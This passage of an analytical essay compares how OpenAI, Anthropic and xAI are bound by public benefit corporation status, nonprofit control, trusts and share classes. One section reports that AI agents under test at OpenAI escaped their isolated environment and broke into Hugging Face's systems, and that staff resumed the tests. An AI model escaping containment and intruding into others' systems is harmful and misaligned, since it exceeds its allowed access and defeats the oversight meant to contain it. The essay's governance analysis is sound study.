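But the nonprofit and the PBC have almost the same directors. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the PBC's. To remove a PBC director for putting profit first, the nonprofit's directors would normally have to vote out one of their own, over a decision most of them had probably taken part in. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to hurry, because it will receive more shares if the PBC's stock rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private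 Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

If the nonprofit fails to act, the attorneys general can use their authority over charities to sue its directors for neglecting its mission. In the coalition's view, this would include cases where the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons or the board kept PBC directors who undermined the mission. California can also enforce the memorandum as an agreement in San Francisco Superior Court.

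California's attorney general has better access to information than most shareholders. Senior executives of the PBC must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the PBC's mission or a change of control, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the proposed change.

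The remedy for a breach is less certain. The memorandum sets no fines, and it gives the attorney general notice of major changes but no express right to veto them. If he suspected that directors had weighed revenue in a safety decision, he would have to prove it and ask a judge for an order. By then the model might have been on sale for months, so stopping an imminent launch would depend on the committee.

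OpenAI's arrangement is strongest on waiver. The PBC cannot amend the charter article containing the mission-only term without the nonprofit's written approval, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. The attorney general might consent, however. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Attorneys general are elected in both states, and a later one may care less about the term than those who negotiated it.

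Another of OpenAI's promises is easier to abandon because it is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. In a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter, the company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The attorneys general made the PBC adopt and publish those principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate.

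### The first year under OpenAI's new terms

In November 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain called the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the company's first plan, from December 2024. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and turned to charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The PBC's directors would at most have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The coalition considered the committee's right of approval the most important improvement. It also listed losses, including the caps on investors' profits and the nonprofit's right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built.

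A second assessment, by Not For Private Gain (2026), followed in September, after a serious accident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test could continue. On 7 July, three days after the agents crashed an internal server, staff resumed the tests.

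The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only term. The cautious wording is right, because carelessness could have caused the accident even if no director considered shareholders' financial interests. The term restricts directors' reasons, which outsiders can rarely see. It also binds only directors, whereas employees apparently made the decisions in June and July. The coalition does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee's power to intervene was of no use.

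There is better evidence that the committee uses its power over releases. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested two delays, had caused others by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. The coalition therefore rated OpenAI "compliant" on this point, but it lacked details of when and why the committee had asked for the delays. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays they don't much mind.

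The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. By late October 2026, the nonprofit was supposed to have a second director who sits only on its board. As of September, OpenAI had not named one, and the two directors it added in July had joined both boards.

OpenAI's statements answer some of this criticism. It said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in August it announced new safeguards and slowed model training. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring when he testified in the Musk case. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant that the nonprofit has no oversight role. But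 his description is odd, because the nonprofit's committee can overrule the PBC on safety.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's directors must balance the same three interests as any other PBC board. The cover of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes this duty without ranking safety above profit, and the purpose clause of its May 2026 charter, which CNA quotes, contains no ranking either. The cover is only a summary, and the charter could rank safety first outside its purpose clause. But if Anthropic had forbidden its directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, it would have had good reason to warn investors prominently, and CNA's comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI mentions a mission-only term only for OpenAI.

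Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that safety could cost them money. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it says the company's public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. This warning describes what the board may do, but it gives no one grounds to complain if the board never does it.

Anthropic recognised early that PBC status was not enough. It wrote in its 2023 account of its governance that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. Its main response was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees hold a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by the company's outside lawyers, explains that these shares let them elect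 a gradually increasing number of directors. They can now elect a majority of the board.

Before its listing Anthropic added further classes, so that it now has five.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
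| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 per cent on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The co-founders decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four people can therefore outvote all the public investors. The trust chooses most of the directors and the founders choose the rest, so investors who are angry about a safety delay cannot vote the board out. They can sell their shares or, if they own enough, sue, though they would probably lose.

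The PBC safe harbour protects a director from losing a lawsuit over a delay, but it does not stop shareholders from replacing her at the next election. At Anthropic, most directors have valuable protection beyond PBC status because they answer to trustees who earn nothing from a launch.

However, neither the trustees nor the founders have to use their votes to put safety first. If Anthropic's directors weigh their safety team's request for a delay and launch on time anyway, they have balanced the interests lawfully. The trustees can leave the board in place if they think the balance was reasonable. If they disagree, they could replace the directors, but perhaps not until after the launch. The trustees are also meant to seek balance, since the trust's purpose, according to the prospectus, is to help ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its goals".

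The trustees' power also has limits. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit notes, and would have to work through the directors they elect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and that the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. A large enough majority of investors can end the trust.

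Anthropic has planned for the trust's shares passing to someone not bound by its mission. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would then still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". This would matter a great deal if those provisions ranked safety above profit, but if they only repeat the duty to balance, the new owner could appoint directors who gave safety very little weight.

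By the four tests, OpenAI has the stronger obligation, because its directors cannot drop its fixed rule on their own. The rule doesn't necessarily make its board more cautious than Anthropic's, because nearly all the directors who must ignore revenue on safety questions also run the business that needs it. Anthropic has no comparable rule, but people with no money at stake choose most of its directors. A board that wants to wait will wait under either arrangement. The rule matters more if the people in charge stop caring about safety, because Anthropic's structure would still protect their discretion.

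### The case against powerful guardians

Some critics think it is dangerous to give anyone this much power over investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, write about "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where such guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that in two of these companies, the guardians hurt or endangered investors and also damaged the cause they were defending.

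When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that nine of the ice-cream maker's eleven directors would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board looked after the company's social mission and could block uses of the brand that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, its objections in one dispute persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

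In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The board opposed sales in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, though not necessarily because of the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what he needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently.

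OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, apparently in part because of safety concerns. Gioino recounts that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in. Altman returned, the directors who had pushed for his removal lost their seats, and several leading safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried argues that the directors risked investors' money and left OpenAI less safe, by their own standards, than before, though he does not accuse them of bad intentions.

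Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The facts of both disputes are well known, but one can draw a different lesson from them. If the boards had done nothing, the licensee would have gone on selling Ben & Jerry's ice cream anyway, and Altman would have kept his job at OpenAI. The Ben & Jerry's directors mainly gave up the leverage of a contract that was about to expire. OpenAI's directors lost more, because they lost all influence over the company.

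Both boards also failed because they had less power than their founding documents suggested. Unilever got around the directors within about a year. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff stay under another chief executive. Because the directors could not carry out their decision, we know less about whether it was a good one.

Most critics of such arrangements expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money, partners' computers and the loyalty of employees who own shares, and so its guardians learn not to object. The law professor Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter quote, wrote after Altman's return that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". Fried and Reiter think investors' power to end Anthropic's trust makes a meltdown there less likely, but concede that it also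 makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

For now, the guardians at both companies seem more likely to be too weak than to go too far. OpenAI's safety committee consists of part-time directors with no known staff, and most of the people who oversee the PBC for the nonprofit also run the PBC. Even Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's current directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy"; he worries about their successors over the coming decades. The public record may also exaggerate how often guardians go too far, because the firing of a famous chief executive is widely reported, while a committee's approval of a model it should have stopped may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

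Fried and Reiter's cases are still useful for deciding what powers to give guardians. In 2023, OpenAI's directors used a drastic power, dismissing the chief executive, and nearly destroyed the company. The Safety and Security Committee can delay one model for three months without dismissing anyone. Employees are much less likely to threaten to resign over a delay, so a committee worried about a launch has less reason to keep quiet.

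## How a company can give up the status

A company becomes a PBC by adding certain wording to its charter and gives up the status by removing it. The difficulty of removing that wording matters more to a founder who wants to bind directors than to one who wants to protect them.

Directors who value public benefit corporation status as legal protection will keep it voluntarily, because dropping it would make their next safety delay easier to attack. But if the status is meant as a commitment, the directors it constrains are the people most likely to want to drop it. They will want to most when it hurts the company most, such as when a rival has just released a better model and the safety team is asking for three more months. If they can drop it then, it doesn't constrain them much.

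A founder who adopted the status to protect directors still has one reason to care how easily a company can give it up. New owners might remove that protection from directors who want it. Delaware law slows them down because the board has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. Investors who dislike a board's caution would therefore have to replace the directors first.

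### The votes Delaware requires

Delaware has had three sets of rules on entering and leaving PBC status.

| Year | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to leave | Special right to a buy-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 90 per cent of every class of shares, including non-voting ones | Two-thirds of every class, including non-voting ones | For shareholders who did not vote for becoming a PBC |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote | Two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote | The same, but not for most listed or widely held shares |
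| 2020 | The ordinary vote for a charter amendment, usually a majority of the voting shares | The same | None |

The 90 per cent rule protected people who had invested in a company run for profit and did not want a majority to change its purpose. So did the buy-out right, which lawyers call appraisal. It let a shareholder who had not supported the change make the company buy her shares at a value set by a court. Shareholders who opposed *leaving* PBC status got no matching right, so someone who had invested because of the mission and was outvoted had to keep her shares or find a buyer.

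Many companies with outside investors could not hope to get approval from 90 per cent of every class of shares. If one class had a million shares, an investor with 100,001 of them could stop the company from becoming a public benefit corporation. Delaware lowered the 90 per cent requirement in 2015 to make the status more accessible. It also made the status easier to give up, since the required two-thirds vote no longer had to include two-thirds of each class, and holders of non-voting shares lost their say. The exception to the buy-out right covered shareholders who could sell their shares on the market.

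The 2020 act went further in the same direction and treated PBC status like most other charter provisions. Boards and investors will try a form more readily if they can leave it later, which is a good argument for the change if you want more PBCs, but the change weakened the commitment. Under the two-thirds rule, shareholders with just over a third of the votes could keep a company a PBC against everyone else's wishes, whereas now they need half.

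Anthropic (2021) and OpenAI (2025) both became public benefit corporations after this change, so the statutory two-thirds rule never applied to either company. Founders can still write a stricter rule into the charter.

Most boards will have little reason to give up PBC status. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo advise companies to state their purpose broadly enough to limit the need for later amendments. Directors of a PBC with a purpose as broad as Anthropic's or OpenAI's can justify almost any launch without giving up the status or its safe harbour. Remaining a PBC for years is therefore weak evidence that the status has burdened a company.

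### xAI's quiet exit

Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC, and had dropped the status by 9 May 2024. A few months before that date, Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting profit before its mission.

The public learned of the change only in August 2025, about fifteen months later, when the business news channel CNBC reported it from Nevada's records. xAI does not seem to have announced the change or given a reason for it. Nevada requires benefit corporations to publish an annual report on their public benefit, and no such report from xAI appears to have come to light. (That would hardly make it unusual among Nevada's benefit corporations.)

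Only xAI's shareholders could have objected. B Lab's model statute, which Nevada's law largely follows, requires two-thirds of every class of shares to approve an exit. This is a higher threshold than Delaware's, and the owners of just over a third of any class could have blocked the change. But a high threshold offers little protection in a private company whose founder and a few sympathetic investors hold most of the votes. Users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and people worried about its safety had no vote and no right to be notified. Once xAI gave up the status, its directors no longer had to pursue a public benefit, so nobody could sue them for neglecting one in later decisions.

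Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit when it restructured, xAI did not have to satisfy an attorney general. It needed only its own shareholders and a filing.

Securities law would at least make a similar exit visible at Anthropic. A listed American company has to tell shareholders what they are voting on and disclose charter amendments publicly, but it does not have to persuade anyone outside the company that the change is wise.

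### Whose consent OpenAI needs

At OpenAI, a majority of the shareholders could not drop the mission on their own. An amendment cannot begin without directors chosen by the nonprofit, and the nonprofit can also veto changes to the mission-only term.

California's attorney general is a further obstacle for OpenAI because his agreement with the company ties the PBC's mission to the nonprofit's. To change only the PBC's mission, the company would have to break the agreement or get him to modify it. If it changed both missions together, they would still match, but the nonprofit's directors would have to defend the change under charity law.

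It is less clear that the agreement's published terms cover dropping PBC status while keeping the mission. OpenAI's directors would have little to gain from doing this, because they would still have to put the mission first on safety but would lose the safe harbour on everything else.

These restrictions are much stronger than xAI's, though two of them are weaker in practice than they appear. Because the two boards overlap almost completely, the nonprofit's directors would mostly be approving their own request. An attorney general can also agree to looser terms. Fried thinks OpenAI might ask for them, and told Fortune (2026) that Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

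### Anthropic before its listing

No public official has a comparable role at Anthropic. The company has both its PBC status and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect, and different people can undo each.

Anthropic designed its trust so that investors could undo it. In its 2023 account, the company said it expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. It also described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It explained that the trust was an experiment, and that few people get something like this right the first time. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power over the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the company's outside lawyers, likewise linked the increase to a growing need for commitment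 as the technology became more powerful.

Neither account gave the numbers, which worried some observers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. A later post based on a reading of the charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that the trust's shares last until the trust converts them, and that Anthropic cannot disempower the trust before then. The post called this result "crazy", and it is hard to reconcile with the failsafe Anthropic described. Anthropic's account is the safer guide, since the company had no reason to invent a weakness in its own structure.

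The website Longterm Wiki has since used an AI model to compare the charter's thresholds with the site's own figures. The results need checking, but they suggest that both posts missed one of the two ways the trust could originally be changed without its consent. Longterm Wiki describes the first as needing 75 per cent of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. The second needed a majority of the founders' shares and a majority of the preferred stock that venture investors hold. If that is right, the 75 per cent figure made the trust look safer than it was, because founders and investors who agreed could have used the second route.

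The first figure rose to 85 per cent one year after the trust's power had fully phased in, according to another check on the same site. Blocking that route then took slightly more than 15 per cent of the votes, instead of more than 25 per cent. An alternative route apparently remained, which required, among other things, the approval of 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock. The site's checks give different dates for the change, November 2024 and November 2025, but both are before Anthropic listed.

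The charter also gave the trust some warning of a takeover. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the company had to give the trust five days' notice before selling or transferring shares with at least half the votes. That is very little time for part-time trustees to meet, take advice and replace directors. The paper favours a threshold of 2 per cent, though without knowing what that would cost the company.

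### Anthropic after its listing

Since November 2026, public investors have had almost no way to remove Anthropic's PBC status. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so they can defeat any amendment. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic* (2026), the weight of their single share adjusts when the company issues more stock. It does not depend on how much of the company they own. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, and selling them did not reduce the founders' share of the vote.

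If Anthropic's charter sets no higher threshold than Delaware's default, the same share lets the founders approve an amendment dropping PBC status once the board has proposed it. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, so at least one of those four would have to support the proposal if all seven vote. Inside the company that holds the share, each of the seven founders has one vote and a majority normally decides. Four directors and four founders could therefore end Anthropic's PBC status, and some of them could be the same people. Libnanews notes that some of the founders' decisions need more than a majority, so more than four founders may have to agree.

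According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no vote on an amendment to give up public benefit corporation status. They could still stop it by removing the directors they elected before those directors can vote on it. They would have good reason to do so, because they would have trouble showing that they had met their own duty if they let the company abandon its duty to balance profit against other interests.

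This makes the trust the main obstacle to an exit that the founders want. Mowshowitz describes a power that lets founders and employees overrule the trust. If they can use it to take away the trust's seats on the board, an exit would take three steps. Founders and employees would end the trust's right to choose directors, the founders would use their 50.1 per cent to elect a new board, and that board would propose dropping the status. The number of employees who would have to agree is crucial, but Libnanews reports only that the trust's share has its own amendment conditions and does not list them.

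The listing seems to have shifted the threat to the trust from a supermajority of investors who wanted higher returns to a group of insiders who already run the company. That should reassure anyone with a protective motive, which roughly means trusting Anthropic's founders and fearing Wall Street. Someone with a binding motive would want restrictions that also apply to the founders.

Under the terms Libnanews describes, the process of ending the founders' share begins when there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, the company takes the share back without paying for it. Ordinary shareholders would then decide the questions that the founders decide today. If the trust still existed, its directors could refuse to propose giving up PBC status.

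If the trust were also gone, investors who wanted to drop the status would face only a delay. KSL reports that once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. With one group up for election each year, investors would normally need to win two annual elections to gain a majority of the board. After that, a majority of the votes would be enough to drop the status, unless the charter required more.

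## What AI developers said about why they chose the form

Anthropic's leaders have said that they chose PBC status partly for protection from shareholders. OpenAI said it chose the form because investors wanted ordinary shares. Both companies were speaking to people they hoped to persuade, so the audience matters when interpreting their statements.

### Protection from shareholder suits

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, gave the plainest statement of a protective motive at Stanford University. In Stanford eCorner's clip *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI*, dated 23 February 2024, an audience member asks what Anthropic owes its investors, given its mission to make AI safe. Amodei replies that the company became a PBC "exactly for this reason" and that the form leaves it "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits".

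She gave the example of a future model, Claude 7, which Anthropic would not release until it knew the model was as safe as it wanted. She said a delay that shareholders disliked would be much riskier in a traditional corporation, but added that the protection was not perfect.

Amodei said the founders had also considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and an ordinary corporation. Her answer suggests two reasons for preferring a PBC. It could sell shares to investors, which a nonprofit cannot do. She also thought that, unlike an ordinary corporation, it offered some protection if the company later disappointed those investors. She didn't explain what was wrong with a limited liability company.

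She probably exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of corporation, because courts usually don't interfere when an ordinary board delays for safety reasons either. But the founders' motive depended on what they believed, and overestimating the risk of a lawsuit would have given them more reason to want protection from one.

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, similarly told TIME in May 2024 that the public benefit corporation form would make it harder for shareholders to sue the board for putting safety ahead of profit. He said Anthropic did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model it was unsure about. He called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate", and said he knew of no way for anyone to sue on the public's behalf to enforce the mission.

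Israel's account is more convincing than most corporate statements because part of it was unflattering. He told a magazine that the public could not enforce the company's mission, and a company that mainly wanted to look bound by its mission would not want its top lawyer to say that. As a lawyer, he was also less likely than Amodei to misunderstand the law.

Anthropic made a more careful claim in its 2023 account of its governance than Amodei later did at Stanford. The company wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" PBC directors to balance other interests against shareholders' financial interests. It called the question of whether directors of ordinary corporations would lose in court for doing the same "the subject of a rich debate". On this account, PBC status still protects directors by removing a doubt about what they may do, but this is a smaller benefit than the one Amodei described.

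### Anthropic's reasons for going further

In its 2023 account, Anthropic also explained why it wanted more than legal protection for directors. It pointed out that shareholders can sue directors and can elect and remove them, and that companies often pay directors in shares. PBC status affects only the lawsuits, so a director who votes to delay a model may still see her own shares fall in value.

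Anthropic's broader argument was about externalities, the harms and benefits a company brings to outsiders. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic thought AI might affect the public more than any earlier technology had, for better or worse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave TIME the same reason for the company's unusual structure. He said markets handle many things very well, but he wanted Anthropic to be equipped for risks they miss, such as threats to national security or AI that disrupts the economy in new ways.

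Anthropic argued that directors lack any incentive to protect people who have no dealings with the company, and it presented the Long-Term Benefit Trust as the remedy. On this argument, a safe harbour would not be enough, because it would only shield directors from lawsuits. The trust gives directors a binding motive, but the motive is mild because the trustees' task is to see that Anthropic balances its goals responsibly.

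The idea for the trust predates OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. Anthropic wrote an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its Series A, an early funding round, in 2021. It incorporated that same year, so the founders seem to have doubted from the start that PBC status would be enough.

The lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust gave the strongest statement that the company wanted to bind itself. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (October 2023), John Morley of Yale Law School and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that Anthropic wanted a legal structure that could "commit the company to safety and responsibility" while allowing profits for investors.

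The lawyers attributed that commitment to the whole arrangement, of which PBC status was only "the company's first step". They wrote that the PBC form "allows" directors to pursue the three interests together. They were describing their own work to other specialists in corporate governance, so they had some reason to present it as more than legal protection for directors. Few parties can enforce the commitment they described. The trust agreement lets Anthropic, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust. The lawyers mention no such right for the public.

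Anthropic also seems to have wanted to avoid copying OpenAI. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that the founders knew the pitfalls of their former employer's nonprofit board, so they created a conventional board responsible to shareholders and had the trust choose some of its members. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said that stability was important to the company: "They don't want their company to fall apart." She was speaking about two weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, when stability was a common concern. Still, a founder who worries about instability will hesitate to give trustees drastic powers, which may explain why Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss its chief executive.

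### OpenAI and its investors

OpenAI first announced its restructuring in December 2024. On 5 May 2025 it revised the plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control, but both versions would have turned the for-profit business into a PBC. In a letter about the revised plan, Altman told employees that the PBC would have "the same mission", which does little to explain why OpenAI wanted one.

OpenAI's lawyers gave a fuller explanation ten days later in a letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), answered a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that had asked Bonta to protect the charity's assets.

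The main reason they gave was the need to raise money. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's existing structure did not offer investors or employees "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of this, and those who did invest had done so on the condition that OpenAI change its structure soon. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. OpenAI argued that it could not carry out its mission if it could not compete with such companies for computers and staff. A PBC would give it "a recognizable capital structure" and make it accountable to investors, while the nonprofit would keep it faithful to the mission.

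The lawyers did not claim that OpenAI needed protection from shareholder suits. Its old structure already gave directors more freedom from investors than PBC status would. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors and employees could earn, with any profit above the caps going to the nonprofit. It told investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, that it might never make one, and that it could spend all its cash on research without owing them anything. According to TIME, OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders.

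Suppose that OpenAI had delayed a model for three months under the old structure and lost $1.5 billion in revenue. An investor would hardly have had grounds to complain, because the company had warned him that it might never earn a profit. A shareholder in a PBC is in a stronger position because her financial interests are among the three things that directors must balance, though the safe harbour would probably still defeat her lawsuit.

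The mission-only term that the attorneys general later required restores much of the old priority on safety issues. The lawyers' letter of May 2025, however, describes only the usual balancing duty. If OpenAI had chosen the form mainly to protect directors who delay unsafe models, it would probably have put a mission-only term in its own plan.

At the time, Elon Musk, in his lawsuit, and the groups that petitioned Bonta were accusing OpenAI of favouring private gain over its charitable purpose. A rule that protects directors who give up profit for the public's sake would not have helped OpenAI against either.

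The lawyers' explanation is open to doubt because they were trying to convince a regulator that the change was necessary, but they would have been unwise to invent it. Bonta's office was already reviewing the restructuring and could ask to see the investment agreements. The explanation also helped OpenAI's critics, because it showed that investors had put pressure on a charity to change its structure.

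Investors' demand for ordinary shares explains why OpenAI gave up its old structure better than it explains why OpenAI became a PBC, since an ordinary corporation could have offered equally familiar shares. A wish for legal protection for its directors might have influenced the choice of a PBC, because PBC directors have more freedom than those of an ordinary corporation. But OpenAI also needed two attorneys general not to oppose the plan, and it would have had great difficulty persuading them that a charity's most valuable asset should become a company run for its shareholders. As a PBC, OpenAI could give investors the shares they wanted and still tell everyone else that its mission had not changed.

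The argument that OpenAI chose the form mainly to protect its directors is therefore weak. The company was moving to a structure that gave directors less protection than they already had, and it was trying to satisfy investors.

### xAI

In the same letter, OpenAI's lawyers called xAI a PBC incorporated in Nevada that "does not have a charitable mission". By then xAI had not been a PBC for at least a year. The lawyers had apparently not noticed the change, even though Musk was suing OpenAI at the time.

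The remark also shows that OpenAI's lawyers put little weight on the form by itself. They believed xAI was a PBC, yet used it as an example of the profit-seeking rivals that might leave AGI in the hands of a few powerful people. Their case for trusting OpenAI depended on the nonprofit's control of the PBC.

xAI's conduct gives little support to either motive. A company that valued legal protection for safety delays would have had a reason to keep the status, and one that wanted to bind itself would hardly have dropped it so quickly and quietly. Musk may have wanted to distinguish his company from OpenAI, which he would soon accuse of abandoning its mission, but that is a guess. On this thin evidence, the case for a mainly protective motive at xAI is very weak.

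### What each audience heard

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Reason or description given | Motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Anthropic | The public | The law permits directors to weigh harm to outsiders, but they also need accountability and incentives | Protective and binding |
| October 2023 | Anthropic's outside lawyers | Specialists in corporate governance | The whole structure should commit the company to safety and still allow profit | Binding |
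| February 2024 | Daniela Amodei | A Stanford audience | Some protection from lawsuits, and the ability to sell shares | Protective and financial |
| May 2024 | Brian Israel | TIME's readers | The board is harder to sue and has flexibility without a mandate | Protective |
| May 2024 | Dario Amodei | TIME's readers | Markets miss some of AI's risks to outsiders | Protective or binding |
| May 2025 | Sam Altman | OpenAI's employees | The PBC will have the same mission | None given |
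| May 2025 | OpenAI's lawyers | California's attorney general | Investors want ordinary shares, and the mission needs their money | Financial |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Prospective shareholders | Directors must balance three interests | None given |

Anthropic's prospectus contains the firmest language about PBC status, but it is poor evidence that the company chose the form in order to be bound by it. Anthropic wrote on the cover that it is "required to balance" the three interests, which describes the law accurately but doesn't explain why the company chose to be subject to it. Anthropic comes closest to giving a reason on the cover when it calls the form "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility.

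A company selling shares also has its own reason to stress such a duty, because investors who have read that directors must consider other people's interests will struggle to argue later that the company hid this from them. Anthropic stood to raise about $79 billion before fees. In announcing the offer price, Anthropic (2026) said that it was selling more than 956 million new shares itself, at $83 each, and that it was making the offering only by means of a prospectus.

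The same warning appears more directly in other parts of the filing. The Straits Times quotes a passage saying that Anthropic's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". CNA reported that the filing also mentions the safe harbour, so it covers the protection for directors as well as the requirement.

Israel is listed on the cover of the prospectus among the lawyers who were to receive copies. His remark to TIME about flexibility is compatible with the word "required", because directors must balance the interests but decide the result themselves. The company emphasised this duty when addressing potential investors, who might lose money because of it, whereas Israel was speaking to a magazine about safety when he emphasised the directors' freedom.

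Earlier, during OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers worried about too much emphasis on safety and asked Israel whether Anthropic's board could do what OpenAI's had done. He told them it could not. According to TIME, he was confident partly because even directors chosen by the trust owe duties to shareholders. The trust was meant to give directors a reason to consider the public, but in this case its limits helped calm investors.

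Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. In his view, the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the prospectus may understate how far Anthropic intends to bind itself, though the lawyers' article may overstate it.

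OpenAI also changed its emphasis depending on the audience. On its website, it makes the stronger claim that a PBC is required to advance its mission. Its lawyers gave Bonta, whose staff could check the statute, the accurate account that PBC directors must balance the mission against two other interests.

The founders also made these statements two or three years after Anthropic chose the form, when they had had time to settle on a good account of their reasons. The 2021 charter that Willison quotes names a public benefit but does not explain why they wanted a PBC. The committee in the 2021 investment documents is valuable evidence partly because it dates from the company's founding.

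### How far protection explains Anthropic's choice

There is a strong case that Anthropic chose PBC status itself mainly for protection from shareholders. Its president and its general counsel both gave this as a reason, and the general counsel had to admit an embarrassing limitation to explain it. The reason also fits the law, which makes PBC directors harder to sue than directors of ordinary corporations.

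Anthropic wanted something more binding than PBC status, and its planned committee suggests that it already thought in 2021 that the form did too little to make directors accountable. If so, it is unlikely to have chosen the form mainly to bind itself. The founders could have expected PBC status to allow directors to put safety before profit, and the committee to give them a reason to do so.

It is less convincing that Anthropic chose its whole structure mainly for legal protection. If the company had wanted only that, it would have had little reason to let outside trustees choose most of its directors, because PBC status already protected it. The trustees are also a risk to management, since they can replace directors who support it. The founders could have kept control through special shares, as many technology founders do.

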